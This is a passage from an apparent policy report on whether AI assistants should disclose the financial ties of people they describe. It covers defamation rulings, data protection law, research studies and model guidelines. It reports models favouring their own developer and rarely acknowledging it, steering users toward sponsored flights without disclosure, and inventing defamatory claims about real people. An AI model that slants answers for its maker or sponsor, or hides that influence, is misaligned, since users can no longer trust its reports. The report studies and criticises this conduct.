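Plenty of charities advertise their state funding, but the claim was presumably damaging to Campact because it campaigns on political issues and readers would expect it to be independent of the government. In the Munich case, by contrast, the publisher objected to a statement that it worked with a particular debt collection company. LG München I held that this alone wasn't damaging enough to make Google prove it, so the publisher had to show that it was false, and it hadn't done so. A bare statement that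 Mr Archer owns shares seems closer to the debt collection statement, while a statement that a supposedly independent patients' group takes money from a drug company would be closer to the one about Campact.

The rest of the Munich case, decided on 28 May 2026, was about whether Google was responsible for the Overviews at all. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, with links. The court replied that the Overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source Google cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it didn't mention the publisher. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Reuters reported on 12 June that Google would appeal (*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026), so a higher court may change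 the result.

A correction form helps Mr Archer or Ms Rowe only if somebody acts on it, and the publisher also struggled to get a correction. Its lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, which should have been in the first one.

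American courts have been slower to hold developers responsible. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it invented an accusation of fraud and embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first of its kind. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that she found a reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken the output as fact. Walters also failed to show that the journalist had believed it.

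*Starbuck v. Google* has so far gone better for the plaintiff. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, including claims that he had a criminal record and that several women had accused him of sexual assault. Google doesn't argue that any of the statements is true. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July to dismiss the case. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot, but Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he dropped that case.

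In *Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois, the author James Keene alleges that AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for the murders of three women. He also alleges that one of these Overviews cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but that the Wikipedia article didn't mention one. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026 and that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. The amended complaint adds statements from as late as 28 September 2026. Google hadn't responded to it by the day after he filed it.

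Neither ruling means that Google defamed anybody. At this stage, a US judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim. Walters got past the same stage in January 2024, when the Gwinnett County Superior Court issued its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, but he lost 16 months later. Some of Starbuck's allegations also rest on weak evidence. He says that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 users, but that figure came from Google's own chatbot. Adams accepted it only because Delaware law requires an allegation at this stage to be possible, not probable.

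### Whose state of mind counts

Actual malice depends on what somebody knew, and usually nobody at the company has read an assistant's answer before the user does. Adams applied the existing rule for institutions, under which the person suing must eventually show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. In Walters's case there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its product sometimes made things up, but that wasn't enough to show actual malice.

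Starbuck and Keene are making a different argument. Both say they warned Google and that the false statements continued. Starbuck's written notices reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. Keene says he first complained in May 2025 and that Google apologised privately for an unknown error.

A warning about a specific false statement is better evidence of knowledge than a general awareness that the assistant makes mistakes, but it may not cover later false statements. If Mr Archer tells a developer that he sold his shares in one company, the developer knows it is false to say he still owns them. It doesn't know that the assistant will later invent a shareholding in another company. The Delaware court hasn't seen what Starbuck's notices said, so it may still have to decide how closely a warning must match the later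 statement. A developer that receives a correction about a tie and does nothing is in a worse position than one that was never told.

This question matters less in Europe. Under the German rule the Munich court applied, a person can get a court order to stop a false statement without showing that anyone was at fault.

### Whether disclaimers help

Most assistants warn users that they can make mistakes. Google relied on such warnings in Keene's case, arguing that ordinary users wouldn't believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to Mealey's' *Google* (2026). Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Adams also declined to consider Google's disclaimers, because nothing before her showed what Starbuck's readers had seen.

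The warnings helped OpenAI against Walters, but the facts were unusually favourable. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes Cason's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it could be inaccurate. Someone reading a summary of Dr Lind's article may see only one line of small print at the bottom of the screen.

LG München I found the argument unconvincing even if users do know that AI makes mistakes. An Overview is a complete statement that people can understand without clicking, like a headline on a front page. The court also noted that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link themselves. A general disclaimer also applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't show readers which one is wrong. "According to a filing from 30 September" is more useful because it identifies the claim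 that might be out of date.

### Whether US platform immunity applies

Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", so people usually can't sue a social network over what its users post. But a company counts as a content provider itself if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

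An assistant that reproduces Dr Lind's entry from a payments register word for word has a better claim to immunity than one that writes its own sentence about her. An assistant that volunteers a tie usually does the latter, since it chooses the fact, connects it with her article and words the result. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that immunity might not cover AI-generated content, but the Court didn't decide the point. *Starbuck* hasn't settled it either, as Google's three arguments for dismissal concerned damages, publication and actual malice, not immunity.

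The Munich court did decide the equivalent European question, holding that Google couldn't use the EU's protections for hosting services because the Overviews were Google's own content.

### What European data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people, and it can apply even when a statement doesn't harm anyone's reputation. The UK has a very similar law. The GDPR doesn't protect companies, which is why LG München I didn't apply it to the publisher. Dr Lind could rely on it, but the company that pays her couldn't.

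The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. If an assistant tells users that Dr Lind "works for" a company she left in 2023, she can object without proving that the error harmed her reputation, and she has a right to have it corrected. Correction is difficult for a language model, which, unlike a database, doesn't store facts about her in one place that somebody can edit. A developer can block answers that contain her name, but that also removes accurate ones, including answers about other people called Lind. In 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities examining ChatGPT concluded that telling users about possible errors helps transparency but doesn't satisfy the accuracy rule.

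The law gives extra protection to some information, including political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Organisations generally can't process it unless an exception applies, such as when the person has clearly made it public. If Dr Lind writes in her article that she is a Catholic, an assistant can probably repeat it, but that exception doesn't cover working out her religion from the school she attended.

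The EU's Court of Justice took a broad view of this in a 2022 case about conflicts of interest. Lithuania required the heads of some publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, which could include the name of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal somebody's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules applied. It also held that publishing such details about these officials went further than necessary to prevent corruption. An assistant that names Dr Lind's spouse to explain a family tie could raise the same problem. It may be enough to say that a close relative works for the company.

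Political donations are harder to classify. A gift of £20,000 to a party is a financial tie that anybody can check, but it also reveals a political opinion. The donor may not have chosen to make it public, since many countries require parties to report large gifts. An assistant has a stronger case for mentioning the donation when the donor is defending that party's policy than when she is discussing a heart drug.

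Newspapers can often avoid these restrictions because the GDPR requires countries to make exemptions for journalism. In the UK, a publisher can rely on the exemption if it reasonably believes that publication is in the public interest and that following the rule would be incompatible with journalism. It is unclear whether an AI assistant can do the same. The Court of Justice said in 2008 that journalism covers disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public, whatever the medium. But in 2014 it indicated that a search engine's listing of web pages didn't seem to qualify, even when the pages themselves did. A private answer to one user is also hard to call disclosure to the public, although telling one person counts as publication in defamation law. So a newspaper might be allowed to print something about Mr Archer's politics that an assistant isn't allowed to volunteer.

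### Lawful disclosures that are still bad ones

An assistant could pass all of these tests and still treat people badly. Suppose the drug's maker bought Dr Lind a $14 lunch in 2019. Disclosing the lunch in a summary of her article would be truthful, easy to support with evidence and unlikely to count as defamation anywhere, but it would make her look compromised by such a small gift. "Dr Lind may have conflicts of interest" is too vague for anyone to disprove or for readers to use.

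The law also gives the dead less protection. In the US and England, families can't sue over false statements about dead relatives, and the GDPR covers only the living. If an assistant falsely says a tobacco company paid a scientist who died last year, possibly nobody can sue, but a user reading her research on smoking will be as misled as if she were alive.

A developer worried only about lawsuits would do best to have its assistant never mention anyone's financial interests. Dr Lind and Mr Archer would then have nothing to complain about, but a user deciding whether to take the drug would read Dr Lind's praise without learning who pays her.

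## How current AI assistants handle sources with interests

Suppose a user gives an assistant Dr Lind's article, with the magazine's note about her fees at the bottom. To handle it well, the assistant has to notice that the fees give her an interest in praising the drug, give her praise less weight, and tell the user about the fees. These are separate abilities, and an assistant with only some of them might mention the fees but repeat her praise as fact, or leave out her remark about side effects without explaining why. Researchers have mostly measured whether assistants give less weight to claims from sources with interests, usually with invented sources, and newer models may behave differently from the ones they tested.

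### Discounting in simple cases

Language models can discount self-interested advice when the interest is obvious. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this with experiments from psychology. They call the ability motivational vigilance, which means weighing a speaker's intentions and incentives when deciding how much to believe a claim.

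In the first experiment, two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contained. The second player's images were harder but had the same answers, and the second player could revise each guess after seeing either the first player's advice or the answer the first player had given privately. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each playing both parts, revised their guesses less towards advice than towards private answers. They also revised less when the players were competing. People show the same pattern, which makes sense because a rival can distort advice but has no reason to distort a private answer.

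The second experiment was closer to Dr Lind's case. Ten models judged recommendations about finance, property and medicine from 16 speakers, who combined four levels of closeness to the listener with four levels of payment. Wu and colleagues compared the judgments with a mathematical model of a rational listener. It assumes that speakers care about a mixture of two rewards:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

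Here λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker is more likely to make a recommendation with a higher joint reward.

Suppose a good product is worth 10 points to the listener, a bad one is worth −10, and the speaker earns a commission worth 20 either way. A stranger with a λ of 0.2 gets a joint reward of 18 from recommending the good product and 14 from recommending the bad one, so the stranger has reason to recommend both. A friend with a λ of 0.8 gets 12 from the good product but −4 from the bad one, so the friend's recommendation is much better evidence of quality. Without the commission, even the stranger would gain only from recommending the good product. A rational listener uses Bayes' theorem to infer the product's likely quality from the recommendation.

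Wu and colleagues had each AI model rate how trustworthy the speakers were, how attractive the payments were and how good the recommended option was. They fed the first two ratings into the rational model and measured how closely its predictions correlated with the third. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. GPT-4o scored 0.91 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.85, but the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.71 and 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself and −0.14 when it advised a user, which is the role relevant to this report.

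These scores measure consistency, not accuracy. A model that rated every recommended option 20 points too high would get the same correlation as one that rated them correctly.

### Weaker results on real adverts

Wu and colleagues then used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Three models rated the product, the value of the deal to the channel and the channel's trustworthiness. The researchers also tried telling the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The table gives the correlations with the rational model, as ranges across four versions of the prompt.

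| Model | Simple cases, average | Adverts | Adverts with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The added sentence raised the correlation in all 12 comparisons, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. But even at the highest correlation, 0.31, the rational model accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

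Transcript length seems to be part of the problem. In one version of the GPT-4o test with the added sentence, the correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and roughly zero for the longest. The drop from the simple cases may also look worse than it was, because correlations tend to be lower when there is less variation to explain. Every channel in the advert test had a sponsor, whereas some speakers in the earlier test had nothing to gain. The models may also have reacted sensibly to product details that the rational model leaves out.

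A long magazine article with one line about fees resembles these adverts more than the simple cases. Telling an assistant to consider incentives is easy and might help it in Dr Lind's case. Telling it to consider her intentions as well could encourage it to speculate about her motives in the answer, so a developer would want to test a version that mentions only incentives.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

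A model can also spot a reason for doubt and then ignore it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models invented workplace conversations in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They measured how far each model followed one source, usually an analyst, with a Source Preference Index:

index = (model's answer − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

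Suppose the analyst says 75% and the other three say 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%. If the model answers 60.5%, it has moved 14.5 of a possible 29 points toward the analyst's figure, so the index is 0.5. An answer of 46% would give 0, and one of 75% would give 1.

An analyst who describes a sound method deserves some weight, so a high index can be reasonable. But Pradhan and Goley sometimes gave the analyst impossible statistics. In one case, the analyst claimed to know the figure to within 0.03 percentage points from 2,400 customer accounts, when the true margin of error would be about 1.7 points. Claude Opus 4.5 identified this flaw every time it reviewed the claim on its own. In the group conversations, its index averaged 0.67 across three topics with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. In the customer example, it questioned the figures in only 15% of its reasoning traces,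 and still endorsed the analyst in about two-thirds of those.

A checklist of error types to look for lowered Opus 4.5's index by 0.39 for impossible statistics, but also by 0.18 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley describe this as blanket scepticism. That seems slightly harsh for Opus 4.5, since its index fell more for the impossible statistics, but two of the other models followed the impossible statistics more closely when given the checklist.

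Some conversations in the experiment also included hints that a source had a conflict of interest, such as a mention that an advertising agency wanted to double its fee based on the results it was reporting. These hints moved the index towards the analyst by an average of only 0.018. Giving the analyst a detailed method and valid statistics moved it by 0.445 when no other source agreed.

The hints were a poor test of how assistants respond to conflicts of interest, so this result is weak evidence of the near-total indifference it seems to show. Some hints were about track record. One said the analyst's model had predicted an earlier outbreak before official surveillance caught it, which is a reason to trust the analyst more. A plain statement such as "The drug's maker paid her $30,000" might have had a much larger effect. The more worrying result for Dr Lind's readers is that technical detail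 can make a source more trusted even when nobody has checked it.

### Reacting to status and nationality

Models also respond to facts about a source that have little to do with its interests. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, and measured how attaching a source to each table changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

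Repetition could reverse this order. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When a single table listed two social media users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. So the models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed. An assistant with the same weakness could treat one paid opinion as five if five websites copied a press release from the drug's maker quoting Dr Lind.

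The sources in this experiment had no financial interests, and the models had to choose between two answers without reasoning first, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat an official who owns shares. It does give a reason not to rely on a model's account of its own judgment. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which source was more credible, the models' answers significantly contradicted their earlier choices in 38 of 195 comparisons.

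An author's stated nationality can also affect how models rate a statement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, with a different description of the author or none at all, for a total of 192,000 ratings. All four models gave lower ratings when the author was described as "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner's average fell by about 6 percentage points compared with when no author was described, and by 24 points on international politics.

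In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Even if that expectation were fair, an author who went against it should be more believable.

Nationality isn't a tie in the sense used here, but names often suggest it, so an assistant with this bias might look harder for Dr Lind's fees if her name were Dr Li. None of these studies tested that, and Germani and Spitale never named an individual author.

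### Telling the user

None of the studies reported here measures whether assistants volunteer a named person's ties. The models had to give ratings, make estimates or choose between answers, and they could do well on all of these tasks without telling anyone about an interest. The closest evidence about a real person is the broadcasters' example of Perplexity quoting JD Vance's cousin without mentioning the relationship, but a single answer can't show how often this happens.

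Even if assistants got better at discounting sources with interests, that wouldn't make up for not telling the user about those interests. If an assistant gives Dr Lind's praise less weight and writes a cooler summary, the user can't tell whether the article was lukewarm or the assistant marked it down. The user also can't object that the fees were small or that an independent trial supports her. If the assistant mentions the fees, the person deciding about the drug can judge how much they matter.

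### The assistant's own conflict of interest

The company that trains an assistant has income to protect, though the assistant itself does not. If training inclines the assistant to favour that company, the assistant's users face much the same problem as Dr Lind's readers.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models favor their makers by changing only the company named in a question. In one test, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. The answer shouldn't depend much on which company the user has in mind, but Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

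The models might have taken this as a question about whether the company was a good investment. That explanation is less plausible for a second test, in which the user shared a tweet built from the writings of Gary Marcus, a critic of large language models. The tweet argued that these models won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the user asked how likely it was that any company would reach AGI this way. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities, further from Marcus's view, when the tweet tagged their maker, Anthropic, than when it tagged another company.

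The models rarely acknowledged this influence. In the investment test, Claude models' reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but seldom included whether it had affected the estimate. In the tweet test, their reasoning usually didn't mention one.

The third test shows that an assistant can show such a bias without saying anything false. A user with an interesting job had been offered a better-paid but duller one, and asked for research papers on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper in terms more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic.

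Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict in 54.6% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer, but in 6.1% when Anthropic was the current employer. Most other models did so less than 1% of the time. The difference between Claude's two rates is partly reasonable, because the bias was also larger when Anthropic was making the offer. But a user who is warned that the assistant has a conflict still doesn't know which papers it left out.

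Betley and colleagues describe models' biases towards their own companies as small, and generally found less bias in newer models. They developed most of their tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse than its competitors. Anthropic's published constitution says Claude shouldn't privilege the company's interests when helping users, so the bias is unlikely to be deliberate.

Hiding names can sometimes reduce bias. In another test, coding agents had to pick the best of four answers, which all came from the same model but were labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, tended to prefer answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 to those labelled as GPT-4o. The bias disappeared when it was instructed to load only the data appropriate for a fair assessment. The same instruction didn't work for OpenAI's Codex, which needed to be told exactly which columns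 to load. An assistant could similarly assess an argument about the company that built it before seeing who wrote the argument, at least when the argument doesn't rely on anyone's testimony.

### When a business pays for the recommendation

A model's instructions can create a conflict more directly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, put 23 models in charge of a flight-booking service. The business that had set up the service asked them to favour airlines that paid it a commission, but left them some discretion. Given a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

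In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight and the model could mention a sponsored alternative. The models that mentioned the alternative failed to say it was sponsored in 65% of cases on average. The table compares five models on the two tests. The ranges cover richer and poorer users, and answers with and without reasoning where the researchers tested both.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Suggested a sponsored flight without saying so |
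|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% |

Of these five models, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the sponsor best and disclosed the sponsorship least. Grok 4.1 Fast did the opposite. So a developer can't assume that a model that protects users from a conflict of interest will also tell them about it.

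Telling models to consider only the customer's interests didn't always work either. Many models then recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended them more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in the second test. The models misled users mainly through what they recommended, how warmly they described it and what they left out.

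### Whether disclosure rules would help

In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that the law should deal with conflicts of interest involving AI agents, which can book, buy and negotiate on a user's behalf. They write that no rule currently requires the companies behind these agents specifically to disclose their conflicts. US endorsement guidelines already call for disclosure of connections that could affect an endorsement's credibility. In theory these guidelines cover AI agents, but it is unclear whether regulators will enforce them that way.

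They first propose that developers and operators should disclose any significant commercial relationship that could influence an agent's decisions, such as a referral fee. The case for a rule is strong because users can't easily discover these relationships themselves. Someone who books a hotel through an agent doesn't see the cheaper hotel it passed over. The flight experiment suggests that leaving disclosure to the model won't reliably fix this.

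Genasci Smith and colleagues think that disclosure alone "fails to resolve the underlying problem", because it helps only users who have the time and skill to understand it and an alternative to switch to. They also want a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, which would forbid companies from steering users towards their own products or partners against the users' interests. Claude Fable 5's answers about job offers support their point, since it often mentioned its conflict of interest and still gave a slanted list of papers.

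The proposed duties would apply only when an agent acts on authority a user has delegated to it, such as when it books a flight. They probably wouldn't apply when it answers a question about one of the developer's critics. The disclosure proposal also concerns relationships with companies that provide services, so it may not cover a developer's interest in what people believe about its competitors.

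### When the named person criticises the assistant's maker

Suppose Mr Archer, an investor, owns a large stake in an AI company and tells an interviewer that a competitor's new model is unsafe. A user asks that competitor's assistant whether he is right. Mr Archer's stake is material because he may gain if customers switch to his company. But the assistant's maker also has a stake, because it may lose those customers.

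If the assistant mentions only his shares, the user will discount what Mr Archer says but not what the assistant says about him. Every sentence may be true, and the answer will still mislead, because it presents one interested party as the neutral judge of another. The assistant could write this instead:

> Mr Archer owns shares in a competitor of the company that built this assistant, so both he and that company have a stake in this question. He bases his claim on a published safety test, which you can read here. The company disputes how the researchers ran the test.

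Many users already know who makes their assistant, but they may not think of it when they read a criticism of Mr Archer. Others can't know, for example when a bank builds its own assistant on another company's model. If the bank has told the assistant not to reveal which model it uses, the assistant can still say that it isn't independent on this question.

If a critic who makes the same claim is a university researcher with no stake in any AI company, the only conflict to disclose is the maker's. The assistant shouldn't search her old grants and jobs for a conflict to balance the maker's.

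Uneven searching for financial ties could mislead users even if the assistant always disclosed its maker's stake. Suppose 50 people criticise the maker and 50 praise it, and 20 in each group have a financial tie. If the assistant mentions 18 of the critics' ties and 6 of the supporters', a user who read all the answers would think ties were three times as common among critics. A user normally sees just one answer, which would not reveal the problem, and Betley and colleagues could detect bias only by comparing many answers.

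A user with a lot at stake could also ask another company's assistant. But if that assistant comes from Mr Archer's company, it has the opposite conflict of interest, so a safety test by researchers with no ties to either company would be a better guide.

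## Writing the rule into a model's guidelines

An assistant is more likely to treat Dr Lind, Mr Archer and Ms Rowe consistently if its developer writes down how to handle their ties. Developers around the world have begun to publish model guidelines, which describe how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is still little independent advice on writing them. None of the rules and announcements discussed here directly addresses the conflicts of interest of a third party such as Dr Lind, but OpenAI's general rules on honesty and fairness largely settle her case.

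### What OpenAI's rules already imply

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every rule a level of authority. Users and operators can't override root-level rules, and they can override user-level rules only by saying so explicitly. Guideline-level rules are the weakest, and a hint is enough to override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't also have to ask for swearing.

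The strongest support for mentioning Dr Lind's fees is the user-level rule against lying, which forbids false statements and also "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". If the assistant has read the magazine's note about her fees and a user asks whether her article is reliable, leaving out the fees would seem to break the rule. A strict reader could argue that it doesn't, because the fees don't change how well the drug works. But the truth also includes how good the evidence is, and a user who takes Dr Lind for an independent expert has misunderstood that.

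The word "deliberately" limits the rule more. An assistant can't deliberately withhold information about a payment it never looked up, so the rule doesn't require it to search the payment registers.

Other rules limit how the assistant can bring up the fees. It must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and OpenAI's examples of steering include concealing relevant facts and "selective emphasis". This is another reason to mention the fees, but it also counts against an answer that spends three paragraphs on them and one sentence on the trial.

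By default, the assistant should also take an objective point of view. On sensitive subjects it should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing somebody, so it shouldn't call Dr Lind a shill in its own words. It should present the strongest arguments for each position, so if it mentions her fees, it should still present her evidence.

Under the root-level fairness rule, the assistant should consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards to similar cases. In OpenAI's example, a user submits the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem twice, once under the name Mike and once under Maria, and both should get the same score. Dr Lind's fees are likewise irrelevant to her arithmetic, but they are relevant to what she says about her own patients. If the assistant mentions them there, it should also mention the fees of a critic who works for the maker of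 the old drug.

Privacy is a weaker constraint in Dr Lind's case, because a payment listed in a public register is not confidential. A root-level rule bars the assistant from sharing private or privileged data without authorisation. If a hospital uploads a confidential contract between Dr Lind and the drug's maker, for example, its assistant shouldn't reveal the contract to patients. But the errors OpenAI wants to prevent also include sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person, which is a reason to check the register before volunteering anything.

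### What the October 2026 version kept and changed

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. A request to summarise Dr Lind's article is one such situation, because the user hasn't mentioned her ties.

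The guidelines still make objectivity the default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and operators can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear. So it shouldn't leave out the fees just because the user seems to admire Dr Lind.

Two of the new defaults may conflict. One is to support human agency, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That favours telling the user about the fees. The other is to follow relevant social norms, and in many settings it is rude to bring up somebody's income uninvited. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that there is also new guidance on using past chats and memories. An assistant could use these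 to avoid repeating a tie the user discussed with it last week.

The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and levels of authority that work much as before. But OpenAI changed its account of what root-level rules are for, putting more emphasis on not exposing private personal information or breaking the law, and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this is a change for the worse, but it gives an assistant one more reason not to look into Ms Rowe's private life.

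Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage about what users might want on reflection. A model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. Similarly, an assistant can tell a user about Dr Lind's fees, but it should still help them prepare to ask their doctor for the drug.

### Four possible policies

A developer that wanted a specific rule on ties could choose between at least four.

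| Policy | Who gains | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Never volunteer a tie | The people the assistant describes, especially those with something to hide | Users who don't know that there is anything to ask about |
| Always volunteer a tie | Users who want to weigh everything themselves | Private people, people with trivial ties, and users who just wanted a short answer |
| Volunteer a tie when it is material and verified | Users whose decision depends on somebody's word | Users misled by someone whose ties aren't on record |
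| Leave it to the operator or user | Operators with unusual needs and users who know what to ask for | Users who never find the setting, or whose operator wants to hide something |

The first policy is stronger than the table suggests. Most people would find it tiresome if they asked a colleague for a summary and also got a background check on the author. If the assistant makes a mistake about Dr Lind, she isn't there to correct it, and a user who cares about her fees can ask. In a similar example from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and an answer that opens with ethical questions about the business breaks OpenAI's rules.

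But that user already knows that tobacco is harmful, whereas Dr Lind's readers may not know who pays her. People rarely ask about a payment unless they suspect one.

Supporters of always volunteering conflicts of interest can argue that silence protects powerful people. Few people read the filings that list Mr Archer's investments, while he can give as many interviews as he likes. OpenAI has a related rule against avoiding controversial topics, on the grounds that refusing to discuss one is "itself a form of agenda" that favours the status quo. A rule without exceptions would also stop an assistant from leaving out the conflicts of people it favours.

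In practice, though, the assistant would still have to choose which ties to mention. Mr Archer has a home town, a pension and a cousin in the civil service, all ties of some kind. A blanket instruction to assume every source is biased would avoid the choice, but it wouldn't help the user decide whom to doubt. Always volunteering ties would also expose Ms Rowe as thoroughly as Mr Archer, though she has far less power.

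As a made-up example, suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions about different people, of whom 200 have a material tie, 300 have an immaterial one and 500 have none. If it mentions every tie it finds without checking, it might report 180 material ties, 270 immaterial ones and 25 false ones. Under the third policy, it mentions only ties that seem material and pass the checks, and it might report 140 material ties, 15 immaterial ones and 2 false ones. It would then miss 40 more material ties but avoid 255 needless mentions and 23 false ones.

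Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a needless mention does a tenth as much harm as a missed material tie. The third policy then does less harm overall if a false claim does at least 63% as much harm as a missed tie. A false claim is probably much worse, because it also damages somebody's reputation.

A harder objection is that the third policy favours people who hide their ties. If Dr Lind works in the US and a colleague abroad has an identical contract, the assistant may find a record only for her. Guessing about the colleague wouldn't fix this, but the assistant can avoid calling the colleague "independent" without evidence.

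The fourth policy makes sense because operators and users often know things that the developer doesn't. A newspaper might want its research tool to list every tie, while a spelling app for children has no reason to mention any. But the developer still needs a default for when nobody has given the assistant instructions. It is probably best to make the third policy the default and let operators and users change it within limits.

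### A draft clause

A clause for the third policy could read:

> When an answer relies on a named person's word and that person gains from being believed, mention the tie if it would change a reasonable user's confidence or decision and a reliable record confirms it. Users can't allow for an interest they don't know about. Leave it out if the user already knows or if other evidence settles the question, and don't search for a private person's ties. State the tie once, in plain words, next to the claim it affects, with its date and size if you know them and any independent evidence for or against the claim. Don't raise or hint at the person's motives unless the user asks about them. If the user does ask, report the evidence and say what it can't show, because a payment isn't proof of what somebody believes. Apply the same standard to people the user likes and dislikes, and to critics and supporters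 of your developer.

The clause doesn't cover a user who asks directly whether the company pays Dr Lind, because the ordinary rules on honesty already cover that. It also doesn't repeat the full checking procedure or the questions about materiality, which a developer could put in a longer policy.

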